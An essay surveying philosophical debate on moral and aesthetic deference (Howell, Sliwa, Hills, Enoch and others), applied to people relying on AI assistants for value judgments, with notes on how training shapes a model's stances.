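# Should people defer to AI assistants on moral and aesthetic judgments?

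## What it means to defer on a value judgment

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude whether they treated a friend unfairly, what they owe an ageing parent, or whether their poem is any good. These are evaluative questions, which concern what is right, wrong, good, fair, beautiful or well made, rather than plain facts such as when a train leaves. Philosophers have long argued over whether a person may settle an evaluative question on someone else's word. Most had human advisers in mind, such as priests, critics and friends, though one based his argument on a machine.

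In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines that Google, whose Maps app guides him easily around New York, releases a second app called Google Morals. A user types in a moral question, such as whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the animal's suffering, and immediately gets an answer. Relying on a phone for moral beliefs seems bad to Howell and, he reports, to many others, even though people don't generally think less of a traveller who relies on one for directions. Howell tries to identify what is wrong with relying on the app for moral beliefs.

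Howell assumes that moral judgments can be objectively true and that quite a few people know the truth about a broad range of them, so the puzzle can't be explained by a lack of moral truths or of people who know them. He thinks something would be amiss in people who simply went along with a moral app, even if they knew it was reliable. *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva, 2022) draws a similar contrast with human speakers. A listener who is told that it is raining may simply believe it, but being told that some war is unjust is different. Howell accepts that taking someone's word can be foolish on a factual matter and wise on a moral one. He claims only that moral deference has a fault that factual deference does not generally have, and that this fault makes it worse, all else being equal.

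### Taking a verdict and weighing a reason

An everyday dilemma from the experiments in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) helps distinguish the terms. Someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. Should the seller keep the promise?

Testimony is someone's assertion that something is so, offered to others as a basis for belief. It is pure testimony when the hearer believes it because the speaker said it, without any supporting reasons. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant what she should do, and it answers without explaining why. If she believes the answer only because the assistant gave it, she is relying on pure testimony, just as she would be if she believed a Matisse painting was beautiful only because a friend said so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony*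 (2024) notes that some philosophers define testimony more narrowly, requiring that the speaker intend to inform or have some competence in the matter. An AI assistant's output may not count as testimony on those definitions.

A hearer defers when she forms and keeps a belief, or acts, because another source holds or states that belief. Howell emphasizes keeping the belief. The assistant's reply may only start the seller thinking. She recalls that her uncle has stopped looking for another machine and would have to begin again, and she concludes for that reason that she should keep her word. The reply prompted her belief but no longer sustains it, so by Howell's definition she has not deferred. One way to tell is to ask what would happen if she learned that the assistant had malfunctioned. If she had deferred, she would no longer have a reason for her belief.

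A person can check an adviser's reliability and still defer. The seller may look into how often the assistant gives sound advice, but she defers as long as she does not try to work out for herself whether this promise binds her. A person can even defer to a former self. Howell imagines a man with amnesia who finds out what he used to believe. If he learns that he once believed his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it now. If he learns that he once thought abortion was wrong, adopting the belief for that reason seems problematic, although he has no reason to think that his former self would deceive him. Worries about other people's honesty therefore cannot be the whole source of the unease about moral deference.

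Assistants often give reasons along with a verdict. Landes and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write four sentences in favour of each option. It argued for selling to the uncle because keeping a promise builds trust and would bring the seller more joy than the money. It argued for the internet buyer because the higher price is a fair market opportunity, the extra $100 could pay for education or newer equipment, and the uncle would probably understand. A seller who changes her mind because she finds one of these points convincing is judging by the reasons, regardless of who offered them. People can learn from a good argument even when a known liar makes it. The seller can also judge some points better than the model can, since she knows how understanding her uncle is.

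People often take advice partly for the reasons given and partly because they trust the adviser. The seller finds the argument about trust fairly good, and moves a little further towards keeping the promise because the assistant has usually been sensible. This is partial deference, in which the adviser's word is one consideration among several. Some philosophers use "deference" only when testimony overrides every other consideration the hearer has. Landes and colleagues side with those who use it whenever testimony carries considerable weight as evidence. In this broader sense, deference is a matter of degree and is hard to detect from outside, because a reader who is given many reasons may still skip them and accept the conclusion.

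### Howell's varieties of deference

A person can do what an adviser recommends without believing what the adviser believes. Howell's example is a man with a shaky sense of style who asks his wife which shirt looks best and always wears the one she picks, without needing an opinion of his own. Howell calls this active deference, and with shirts it seems harmless. The seller can likewise honour the sale on the assistant's word without forming an opinion. In doxastic deference, the man also comes to believe that the shirt looks best, and Howell finds it strange for him to assert that plaid looks great on plaid if he cannot see that it does. Howell suspects that active deference is less innocent in moral matters than in matters of dress, though he argues mainly about belief. One clear difference is that a badly chosen shirt affects the man who deferred, whereas the seller's broken promise would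 harm the uncle.

Moral deference also varies with what the adviser supplies, which is sometimes only facts. A person may conclude that eating meat is wrong by trusting someone who has worked out how abstaining affects markets, or who knows the science of animal suffering. Howell calls this empirical moral deference and finds it largely unproblematic. The seller would do the same if she took the assistant's word that her uncle could not find a comparable laptop for $200, and decided for that reason to keep the promise.

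In derivative moral deference, the adviser weighs the asker's own values to reach an answer. Howell imagines a man whose parents ask him whether they were good parents. The man believes that he should not lie and that he must honour his father and mother, so he asks his priest, who shares those values and has more practice at seeing which duty takes priority. A seller who cares about both keeping her word and paying her rent might use an assistant this way. Howell finds such cases somewhat troubling, and more so when the asker does not know which values the answer was based on, or does not know that they were her own.

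Foundational moral deference goes further, because the person adopts a value that does not follow from any she already has. The seller might see no reason why a promise should bind her once she gets a better offer, then come to believe that it does only because the assistant says so. Howell finds this the most troubling variety because such a belief stays isolated from the person's character. It lacks the support of her feelings and her other reasons, which a verdict that someone else derived from her own values would have, even if she could not have reached it herself. Needing to ask the way from New York to Boston shows only a lack of information, but needing to ask whether suffering is wrong suggests that the person also lacks the ordinary feelings about suffering, which the answer will not supply.

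Howell thinks that a sociopath, who has the fewest moral resources of his own, should often defer to others. Howell's ranking therefore does not imply that people should avoid foundational deference before other kinds. He sees a fault in the condition of the person who needs to ask, but asking may still be the best thing that person can do.

### Optimists and pessimists

The philosopher Robert Hopkins introduced the term "pessimism" into the debate about moral testimony, and writers on art took it up. Pessimism is the view that deference on evaluative questions is wrong or second-best in a way that deference in general is not. Optimism is the view that deference on evaluative questions is legitimate under the same conditions as deference on other questions. Someone can hold either view whether or not she trusts moral advisers. An optimist may refuse to follow most of them because she thinks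 they are unreliable, as she would with a bad weather forecaster, and a pessimist may still object to deferring to an adviser she grants is right nearly every time.

Pessimists disagree about what is wrong with deferring. Unavailability pessimists hold that nobody can gain knowledge of an evaluative matter by taking someone's word for it. On this view, a seller who takes the assistant's word that she should keep her promise does not know that she should, even if it is true. Some reach this position by denying that there are evaluative truths to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a problem with this in the case of art. If nobody can know that a painting is beautiful, the person standing in front of it does not know it either, and the contrast between seeing and hearsay, which most pessimists want to preserve, disappears. Others accept that there are such truths but hold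 that knowing them requires meeting a special condition, such as having seen the painting. In ethics, Howell finds few defenders of the view that deference can never yield knowledge. He thinks it difficult to see why one person could not learn moral truths from another if those truths are objective and knowable.

Unusability pessimists grant that the seller could know from the assistant's reply that she should keep her promise. They object to her relying on the reply because doing so conflicts with a norm that has nothing to do with whether she would know. The norm might be that people should grasp for themselves the reasons behind their moral beliefs, or that they should form their tastes by exercising their own faculties. Some versions say that she ought not to form the belief at all, while milder ones say that she may, but that she loses something valuable by doing so. People who build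 assistants can answer a critic who doubts the verdicts by making them more accurate, but greater accuracy gives an unusability pessimist no reason to change her mind.

Almost nobody holds that deference is always wrong. Howell allows it in emergencies and thinks that young children must defer if they are to become moral agents at all. He also thinks that an ordinary adult who could not learn a moral fact in any other way without substantial sacrifice should perhaps almost always defer, since she is otherwise likely to do something wrong. He still considers deference second best in such cases, and compares it to using a flathead screwdriver when no Phillips is available. Crisp makes the same allowance in *Moral testimony pessimism*, where he calls reliance on moral testimony *pro tanto* bad, meaning that other considerations may outweigh what is bad about it. Fileva defends only a moderate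 pessimism, and some who worry about deference in the arts still recommend it to complete beginners.

### Where an assistant's verdict comes from

A real assistant acquires its tendency to answer one way or another in stages, whereas the thought experiment leaves the source of Google Morals' answers unspecified. The developer first trains a model to predict the next words in an enormous body of human writing, in which people praise, blame, apologise and review films. The developer then usually fine-tunes the model on example answers and adjusts it towards answers preferred by raters, who may be people or AI models (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, *Value Drifts*, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself writes training examples and ranks possible responses using the constitution, a document that sets out the values the company wants it to have. OpenAI keeps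 a comparable document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives as a reason for having one that people need a say in how a model trades off values, because intelligence alone does not settle this. OpenAI concedes that training can still inadvertently teach behaviour at odds with the Spec. When the seller types her question, the model's reply reflects the tendencies it acquired through all this training.

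Experiments on small open models show that a model's stance on value questions depends a great deal on the developer's training data. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on two popular sets of example answers and tracked the stance of their replies to 550 value-laden questions. Training on real conversations between people and an earlier chatbot raised one model's probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on synthetic task instructions left its neutrality almost unchanged and made it 15 points more likely to support immigration. Later training on standard preference ratings changed such stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers often expressed similar values. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on known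 mixtures of survey answers from two groups with opposing majority views, such as Democrats and Republicans. On questions covered in training, the models favoured the larger group's views by more than its share of the data, though much less so when they reasoned before answering.

The seller sees none of this, though it affects which kind of deference she is engaged in. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, say that "good values" does not mean a fixed set of correct values, and they acknowledge a commercial incentive that might affect which traits Anthropic brings out in Claude. A verdict on the laptop therefore reflects a weighting of loyalty against money that comes from other people's writing and a company's decisions. If that weighting happens to match her own, she has deferred derivatively without knowing it. If it does not, she may have adopted a value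 that isn't hers, which comes close to the foundational deference that troubles Howell most. She cannot tell from a confident reply which has happened. If she told the assistant what she cares about and asked it to work from there, she would at least come closer to the man who wanted only a calculation from his priest.

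## The case for deferring on moral questions

People often ask a friend whether they are being fair and simply accept the answer. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that this habit refutes any general rule against moral deference. She thinks the cases that made moral testimony seem suspect are peculiar, and she starts instead with three everyday ones.

In Sliwa's WEDDING case, Tom and Sara wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who have more money than Sara's, to pay the larger share of the costs. In TRIP, Anna, a journalist leaving for a conflict zone, can't decide whether dodging her family's questions to spare them worry would amount to lying. In FRIENDS, Susan can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl in her class or bullying her. They all ask a friend whose judgement they trust, and Sliwa sees nothing wrong with their relying on the answer.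 But they are accepting moral testimony, because they adopt a moral belief on someone's say-so. So it is not always wrong for a mature adult to rely on moral testimony from a source she knows to be reliable.

Even if Tom and Sara already knew that Tom's parents would happily pay, they could still be unsure whether it is reasonable to ask, and no further fact about the parents' feelings would settle that. Sliwa uses this version of the case to answer a sceptic who suspects that the couple only want a fact, such as how the parents would take the request.

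Alison Hills, perhaps the best-known pessimist, accepts taking moral advice but distinguishes it from relying on testimony. On her account, someone who takes advice uses it to guide her own reflection, whereas someone who relies on testimony just believes what she hears. Sliwa thinks Hills draws the line in the wrong place. Tom and Sara will save money if it is fair to ask, so if they reflect further, self-interest may lead them to reject an unwelcome answer. People also reflect on factual testimony, as a patient should if a trusted doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. Sliwa concludes that advice is testimony about what to do, and that hearers reflect on it as much as the occasion requires.

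### Why someone else may judge better

Bias is one of two reasons Sliwa gives for trusting another person's moral judgement over one's own. In Sliwa's example, Susan is likely to make excuses for her friends, and she can know this without knowing how much to correct for it. If she tries, she may overcorrect and treat harmless jokes as cruelty. A friend outside the group doesn't have this problem.

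The other reason to defer is that some people make finer moral distinctions than others. Sliwa compares seeing that something is unfair to reading an X-ray. Doctors learn to tell disease from stray blotches by looking at many images, and someone who grew up with several siblings may likewise have had more practice with fairness than an only child. A student from a minority group may be quicker than her white classmates to see that a joke is racist, even if they oppose racism as firmly as she does. A doctor has the same two reasons to show an X-ray to a colleague. She may be too hopeful that the patient is healthy because he is her friend, or she may have seen too few images of this kind.

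Jones (1999) had already argued from a case like the racist joke, in a paper on second-hand moral knowledge. Peter lives in a cooperative house that admits new members only by unanimous vote. The women in the house have turned down several men as sexist. Peter opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. When he can't grasp the women's reasons, he feels it would be irresponsible just to trust them. He comes to think the decisions are unjust and moves out. Jones believes he should have taken the women's word for it.

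In a review of Jones's paper, Wiland (1999) doubted that Peter would be taking anyone's word on a moral matter. The women might tell him only that a candidate treated men and women differently, and Peter could then conclude that the candidate was sexist from his own principle that such treatment is generally unjustified. Jones replied that almost all norms of social interaction differ by gender, so treating men and women differently can't be enough to make a man sexist. Peter has to learn which differences are unjustified, and that is a moral judgement. Jones seems to be right, because Peter already had the principle and had met the candidates but couldn't see that the principle applied. *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege* (Chamberlain, 2024) extends this argument to philosophers, whose work seems to demand a critical stance towards everything. It argues that they too should start from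 trust when marginalised people testify about the wrongs they experience.

Some people reject moral deference because they doubt that anyone is a moral expert. Sreenivasan (2015) argues in *A Plea for Moral Deference* that this doubt rests on a confusion. Even if every normal adult could in principle work out every moral truth, it would not follow that all of them have learned equally much so far. Nearly everyone agrees that children should defer to their parents, who have had longer to learn. Anyone who denies that a grown child might still learn from them would have to claim that moral learning stops early in adult life, or that the gap closes on the day the child comes of age. Deference requires only that someone else reliably knows something the asker does not.

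Sreenivasan also denies that anything is wrong with such deference, which is more than many of its defenders claim. He imagines a host whose poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. The host, who has a small flat and a baby, could offer his floor, pay for a modest hotel, or ask a friend with more room. He wonders whether generosity requires him to pay, so he asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity. She says that paying would be excessive and that the friend's couch is perfectly good. The host believes her without seeing why she is right.

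Pessimists say that the host misses out on understanding by deferring. Sreenivasan agrees that understanding is valuable, but replies that if the host cannot work out the answer, he can only defer, guess or do nothing, and none of these would give him understanding. Its value is therefore no reason to avoid deferring in particular. If he could and should have worked out the answer, his fault was in not doing so, and he would have been equally at fault had he guessed. This reply works well for a host who is stuck, but less well for one who could have found the answer and stopped trying because he could call Gina, since the chance to defer is what kept him from thinking.

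### The cases that look wrong

Sliwa still has to explain why some moral deference is disturbing. In SUIT, Sam sees a child drowning in a lake. He thinks that a rescue would be good, but it would ruin his expensive new suit, so he phones a friend for advice. He saves the child because the friend tells him to. Sliwa agrees that something is badly wrong with Sam, but she thinks the problem is his ignorance, since anyone with ordinary moral sensitivity would see that a child's life matters more than a suit. Given that ignorance, phoning is the best thing he can do. Sliwa compares him to a person with severe colour blindness, who is right to ask others about colours because almost anyone sees them better than he does.

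She tests the diagnosis on a case that involves no moral question. Mark, a sexist, has met plenty of clever women at college but remains unsure whether women are less intelligent than men, so he asks a friend and believes the answer. Asking the friend looks bad too, but nobody concludes from it that people shouldn't take each other's word on facts.

In another standard example, Eleanor comes to believe that eating meat is wrong merely because a reliable friend tells her so. She isn't at fault for being unsure, because the question is hard. Sliwa objects that thoughtful people disagree about it, so Eleanor would have formed the opposite belief if she had happened to ask someone else. Similarly, if distinguished experts are split on whether a painting is a Monet, its owner can't settle the matter by picking one of them. This is a large concession for an optimist, because Sliwa's own principle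 implies that people shouldn't rely on one adviser's verdict about abortion, eating meat or capital punishment, however sensible that adviser usually is.

Sliwa adds that some people ask for advice for other reasons. One woman consults her mother before every hard decision so that she can blame her mother afterwards. This is a fault, but it is not specific to moral advice, since a laboratory scientist who leaves all the data to his partner so that he can blame the partner has the same fault.

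Lewis (2020) argues that the optimists' explanations, even taken together, cannot account for every troubling case. Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, describes a person who is neither ignorant nor evasive but who defers again and again, sometimes because she is uncertain and sometimes because her judgement is clouded. The pattern looks objectionable even though no single occasion does. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, considers what happens after the belief is formed. Someone who learns about the mating habits of arctic foxes from a friend can reasonably go on citing that friend for twenty years. But if she learns from the friend that hunting the foxes to extinction is wrong, and after twenty years can still offer no other reason, something is missing. Knutzen grants that optimists have shown that people should sometimes defer, but he thinks their most convincing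 examples are one-off decisions, which the person can and should think through later.

### Enoch's argument from moral risk

Sliwa shows that deferring is often innocent. Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that it is sometimes a duty. When war breaks out in the Middle East, he tends at first to think Israel's part in it justified, and within a few weeks he is ashamed of having thought so. His colleague Alon makes the criticisms from the first day that Enoch comes to accept later. Enoch then imagines another war in which they disagree in the same way, and he has to cast the deciding vote on paying for it. He knows every relevant fact that Alon knows, but he thinks he should vote according to Alon's judgement.

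The reasoning behind this verdict has four premises:

1. Other things being equal, a person ought to minimise the risk that she acts wrongly.
2. She has good reason to believe that someone else is more likely than she is to be right about the question she faces.
3. If so, she runs a smaller risk of acting wrongly by following that person's judgement than by following her own.
4. Other things are equal: nothing else of enough weight counts against deferring.

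She therefore ought to defer. The first premise extends a standard that people already accept for other risks to cover moral uncertainty. A driver who suspects that her brakes are failing, and who could easily take the bus, wrongs other people by driving even if she hits nobody. Knutzen, though not an optimist, finds this part of the argument especially compelling and says that refusing to defer to someone better placed can be reckless. Howell's allowance for ordinary adults rests on the same concern.

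Pessimists can most easily challenge the fourth premise. If a person gives up something important each time she defers, such as understanding or her own development, other things are not equal. But if she judges for herself and gets it wrong, she may wrong other people, so the premise is hard to reject when the stakes for them are high. It is easier to reject when the decision can wait, because she can suspend judgement and keep thinking.

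Enoch agrees that moral deference seems fishy, and he traces this to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgement. Guilt, indignation and admiration respond to the particular things that make an act right or wrong, such as a child's humiliation, and not to the bare fact that it is right or wrong. Philosophers call attitudes toward those particulars *de re* and attitudes toward the bare fact *de dicto*. A man who knows only from a friend's verdict that he wronged his sister can regret having done something wrong, but he can't yet regret what he did to her. The same unease arises with any evidence that suggests an act is wrong without indicating why. Relying on a buzzer that reliably sounded before wrong acts would be just as unsettling, even though no testimony would be involved. On this account the unease is reasonable, but a person may still be obliged to defer.

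### How much a better adviser helps

The size of the benefit depends on how much better the adviser is. Take the laptop seller again, and suppose that on yes-or-no moral questions like hers she is right 70% of the time and her adviser 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that her being wrong makes it no more or less likely that the adviser is wrong. Out of 1,000 such questions, the expected results are:

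| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seller right | 595 | 105 |
| Seller wrong | 255 | 45 |

The seller and her adviser disagree on 360 questions, and the adviser is right on 255 of them, or about 71%. If she keeps her own answer on those questions, she will be right only 29% of the time. When they agree, they are right on 595 of 640 questions, or 93%, so she also gains when the adviser only confirms her answer.

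This result holds even if the adviser's and seller's errors are not independent. If the adviser went wrong only on questions that the seller also got wrong, they would disagree on 150 questions and the adviser would be right on all of them. If they never went wrong on the same question, the adviser would be right in 67% of their disagreements. Shared errors mostly reduce the value of agreement. In the first scenario, the two would be right only 82% of the time when they agreed, and the seller would feel more reassured than she should.

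The yes-or-no format matters somewhat more. One party to any disagreement must be right if there are only two possible answers, but both may be wrong if there are several. The share of disagreements in which the adviser is right could then fall to 63%, and the seller's to 26%, so the adviser would still be more likely to be right.

The result depends most on the assumption that the 70% and 85% figures apply to the question at hand. Suppose the seller's 70% is an average of 95% on easy questions and 45% on hard ones, in equal numbers, while the adviser scores 85% on both. When they disagree about an easy question, the seller is right about 77% of the time. If she trusts herself on the easy half and defers on the hard half, she will be right on 90% of all questions, compared with 70% on her own and 85% if she always defers. Whether to save a drowning child is an easy question, so nobody should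 let the child drown because a normally sensible friend says to. To decide when to defer, the seller needs some sense of which questions she finds hard and some evidence of the adviser's record, which is a separate problem.

The calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad. If the adviser says the seller may break her promise, but she believes doing so would be a serious betrayal, she faces a 29% chance of betraying her uncle for $100. She might reasonably keep her word even though the adviser is probably right. Enoch's first premise concerns the risk of wrongdoing, so it is natural to weigh how serious each possible wrong would be.

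### If there are no moral facts

These percentages make sense only if moral answers can be right or wrong. Someone who denies this may say that an adviser has nothing to be expert about. The philosopher Sarah McGrath turned the unease about deference into an argument against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, set out the argument in three premises. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not seem suspicious. But it does seem suspicious. The conclusion is that moral realism is false.

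McGrath presents this as a puzzle for realists, who have to explain why people treat ethics so differently from geography. Sliwa rejects the third premise as a general claim, for the reasons already given, and adds that dropping realism wouldn't help much. Emotivists, who hold that moral statements only voice feelings, can easily explain why nobody should defer. But Sliwa thinks they can't explain moral disagreement, since two people who voice different feelings don't contradict each other. Later expressivists still took moral judgements to express attitudes, but in trying to explain disagreement, they allowed for deference. Allan Gibbard holds that to call an act wrong is to express acceptance of norms that forbid it, and that when another person finds a norm credible, and conditions are right, "I must take that as favoring my own accepting the norm". A person can therefore defer on moral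 questions without believing in independent moral facts. Davia and Palmira make a similar point about Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard, who derive morality from what it takes to be an agent. On her view the answers don't depend on whom one asks, so she too has to explain why people are suspicious of moral deference.

The puzzle disappears only if moral answers vary from person to person or do not exist. But even a relativist who thinks the seller's own commitments settle whether she should keep her promise can hold that she is mistaken about what they imply, and a clear-headed friend may notice the mistake before she does.

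Davia and Palmira's own solution relies on how McGrath restricts her claim. She applies it only to pure deference, where hearer and adviser know the same non-moral facts and think equally clearly. This excludes a teacher who asks a colleague what grade a disruptive student's essay deserves because he fears his irritation with the student will affect his marking. Davia and Palmira argue that without any such differences, the two people are equals on the question, and that it is unreasonable on any subject to give up one's own view entirely for an equal's. The suspicion would then be justified without casting doubt on moral facts.

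The restriction also shows that some optimists and pessimists disagree about very little. Like the teacher, Tom, Sara and Enoch (before his vote) all distrust their own judgement, so McGrath could accept what the optimists say about these cases. Fletcher (2016) observes in *Moral Testimony* that pure deference is very hard to find in practice, because people usually consult those whose values they share. If a mother tells her son not to lend rent money to a friend with a heroin addiction, he learns something about how likely she thinks the friend is to recover. Sliwa doubts that anyone can sharply separate learning to apply a norm from coming to accept it. If she and Fletcher are right, a pessimism limited to pure deference doesn't apply to most everyday requests for moral advice.

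McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, states the optimist's position on knowledge as the No Difference Thesis, which holds that moral and non-moral testimony do not differ in principle in how they pass on justification for a belief. She argues that every major theory of testimony supports this thesis. Reductionists say that a hearer needs her own grounds, from perception, memory or inference, for trusting a speaker. Non-reductionists say that she may trust the speaker unless she has reason for doubt. Neither requirement depends on what the testimony is about. If the thesis is correct, the seller can come to know from a reliable adviser that she should keep her promise. The thesis does not answer unusability pessimists, who can accept that she knows this.

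### The case for an AI adviser

The optimists make their arguments without mentioning what kind of thing the adviser is, so people who favour AI advisers can use them almost unchanged. Sreenivasan notes that people can defer only if they have time to ask and know of someone suitable who is available. Gina may be asleep or tired of the subject. An AI assistant answers within seconds at any hour, including for people who have no one like Gina or are too ashamed to ask her.

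The other advantages match Sliwa's two grounds for seeking advice. An assistant has no stake in the user's quarrel. It isn't Susan's classmate and won't have to pay for Tom and Sara's wedding, whereas the friends and relatives people usually consult often have loyalties of their own. It also draws on far more recorded experience of promises, families and betrayals than any one friend could have, and Sliwa's comparison with X-rays suggests that a judge learns to make fine distinctions through wide exposure. Tests are needed to establish whether assistants have learned to make them. If they have, Enoch's argument implies that a person facing a serious decision may be obliged to consult one and follow its judgement over her own.

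Jones distinguishes testimony that something is true, such as that a remark was sexist, from advice about what a particular person should do. Advice usually requires detailed knowledge of the person's values and circumstances, so she thinks it is appropriate mainly between people who are close to each other. Strangers can offer testimony, in her view, if the hearer has reason to trust them. An assistant is usually more like a stranger, so it may be better placed to tell Peter that a candidate's behaviour was sexist than to tell him whether to move out.

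Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018) propose a way round this limit in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. They model their adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, has no interests at stake, feels no distorting passion and judges consistently. The adviser would be just as disinterested, calm and consistent, but it would work from each user's own principles and values, whereas Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict. If a seller told it that she puts family loyalty above modest sums of money, it would tell her what that implies for the laptop, including implications she would rather not see. They argue that the adviser would compensate for human psychological limits, help users reconcile their principles with their particular judgements, and strengthen their moral autonomy.

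In Howell's terms, this is derivative rather than foundational deference. It would suit Peter, who has good principles but trouble applying them. It would help Sam much less. He gives his suit so much weight that he can't decide whether to save a child, and an adviser that worked faithfully from his priorities might not be able to decide either. By Enoch's argument, Sam should defer to an adviser with better priorities than his own.

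## The argument from moral understanding

People who follow a better adviser will do the right thing more often, but they may have no idea why it is right. Hills thinks this is a serious loss. Her main example, from *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but has recently noticed that eating it raises moral issues. She takes a reliable friend's word that it is wrong instead of thinking the issues through herself.

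Sliwa attributes the unease about Eleanor to disagreement among thoughtful people about eating meat. To set that disagreement aside, suppose that eating meat is wrong because farmed animals suffer, and that the friend knows both that it is wrong and why. Eleanor now has a true belief from a good source, and Hills can allow that Eleanor knows eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor still lacks what Hills calls moral understanding.

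### What Eleanor can and cannot do

Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, defines moral understanding as a grasp of why a moral claim is true. To have it, a person must judge correctly both that an act is wrong and what makes it wrong, and she must have six abilities to at least some extent. Applied to meat, they look like this:

| Ability | Example | What the friend's verdict gives Eleanor |
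|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See the point when someone describes how pigs suffer on farms | No explanation to follow |
| Explain the verdict in her own words | Tell her brother why she has given up bacon | Only "my friend says it's wrong" |
| Draw the verdict from the reason | Learn how farmers keep pigs and conclude that eating pork is wrong | The conclusion without the step |
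| Draw a verdict in a similar case | Learn how farmers keep hens and reach a view about eggs | Nothing, since eggs aren't meat |
| Supply the reason for the verdict | Hear that eating meat is wrong and identify suffering as the reason | A guess |
| Supply the reason in a similar case | Hear that wearing fur is wrong and identify the reason | A guess |

Eleanor can act on her new belief by ordering the vegetable curry, refusing beef as well as lamb, and telling other people that eating meat is wrong. But she doesn't know how it applies to less obvious cases. If eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, then meat grown from cells in a laboratory may be acceptable and eggs from caged hens may not be. If it is wrong because animals are killed, slaughtering them painlessly would not make it acceptable. The friend's verdict fits both explanations, so it gives Eleanor no way to choose between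 them. As an ordinary adult she could probably work some of this out, but she hasn't tried.

A person can also understand something without knowing it. Hills imagines someone who reads in an otherwise very inaccurate textbook that Pol Pot was responsible for millions of deaths, and concludes that he was evil. The textbook is too unreliable to give the reader knowledge, but the claim happens to be true, and the reader understands why being responsible for those deaths made Pol Pot evil. By the same reasoning, someone could understand a moral question with the help of an assistant that is often wrong, as long as it gets the relevant facts right this time.

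Hills adds that a person can't understand why an act is wrong if it isn't wrong, or if she has mistaken the reason. People can also believe they understand when they don't. So a user can't conclude that she understands why an act is wrong just because she finds an explanation clear and satisfying.

### From understanding to a reason not to trust

The argument against relying on testimony can be set out in two premises and a conclusion:

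1. Good character, being able to justify oneself to others, and morally worthy action all depend on having moral understanding and using it.
2. Believing a verdict on someone's word does not ordinarily give a person moral understanding.
3. An adult who is able to think a moral question through therefore has strong reason not to settle it by trust.

This argument does not depend on doubts about the adviser. Hills agrees that much moral testimony is unreliable, but she thinks people often have a different thought, that they should decide moral questions for themselves. She regards this as an ideal that other considerations can outweigh. Like Howell, she makes an exception for children. Adults who lack the experience a question calls for, or who are bad at weighing values against each other, may also do better to trust testimony if they cannot get or follow advice that explains the answer.

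### Character and answering to others

Hills holds that a good person responds to moral reasons in her judgements as well as in her feelings and actions. She describes a man whose seriously ill friend asks him to help her kill herself. He is unsure what to do, consults a parish priest whom he rightly holds in the highest regard, and does what the priest says. Both men now know the right thing to do, but if the priest gave his verdict without explaining it, only the priest has responded to the reasons. Hills calls a virtuous person her own moral compass, in contrast with someone who merely has access to one. Altepeter quotes this contrast in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* and connects the image with Aristotle's comparison of a virtuous person to a carpenter's rule.

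This plausibly describes an ideal, but it is less clear what people who fall short of it should do. In a 2013 survey of the debate, Hills compares the problem with drinking. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one may do better not to start. Likewise, Hills thinks some people should develop their moral judgement by using it, perhaps with a good adviser's help, while others should find someone who can tell them what to do. She concludes that trusting moral testimony is "not always morally unacceptable". The premise about character is therefore strongest for people like Eleanor, who could improve by trying.

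Understanding also matters when other people ask for an explanation. In a case devised by Philip Nickel, a mother tells her son not to lend rent money to an addicted friend. Boyd (2019) says in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that if the friend asks why, "because my mother told me so" is hardly a satisfying answer. Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, asks whether someone who trusts moral testimony can pass such a request, or the blame, back to the speaker. The son could send his friend to his mother, who might explain the refusal very well, but the friend could fairly complain that the son should know why he himself is refusing the loan.

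The demand for justification is weaker in Eleanor's case, because nobody has much of a complaint if she stops eating pork. It is strongest when a decision leaves someone else much worse off. By Enoch's argument about moral risk, people also have most reason to follow a better judge in those decisions. A person who refuses a friend's request on good advice may owe him an explanation that she can't yet give, but she would owe him more if she had refused on her own poor judgement and been wrong.

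### Moral worth and Sliwa's reply

For Hills, an action has moral worth when a person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first shopkeeper's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but giving correct change is right because of something about honesty and his customers, not because someone told him to do it. Eleanor's decision to give up meat has the same defect, since the animals' suffering plays no part in it.

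Sliwa replies that testimony doesn't prevent moral understanding. A speaker can say that an act is wrong because it is cruel, so the hearer learns the reason as well as the verdict. Even when the hearer learns only the verdict, her asking can be morally worthy, because she wants to do the right thing and acts on a good reason to believe that someone else is better placed to find out what it is. She would deserve blame if she refused to ask because she wanted the moral credit for herself.

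Sliwa doubts that relying on moral advice makes an action less praiseworthy. In one example, Sam phones a friend for advice before he saves a drowning child. If he had relied on his own reasoning instead and happened to decide correctly, it isn't clear that the rescue would deserve more praise, because he would have gambled with the child's life when he could have asked someone more likely to be right. Sam's ignorance keeps him from acting with full moral worth whether or not he phones. Sliwa also finds it odd to worry about credit at all, since nobody asks whether a weak swimmer got full moral credit for saving a child when she called out to a friend to jump in.

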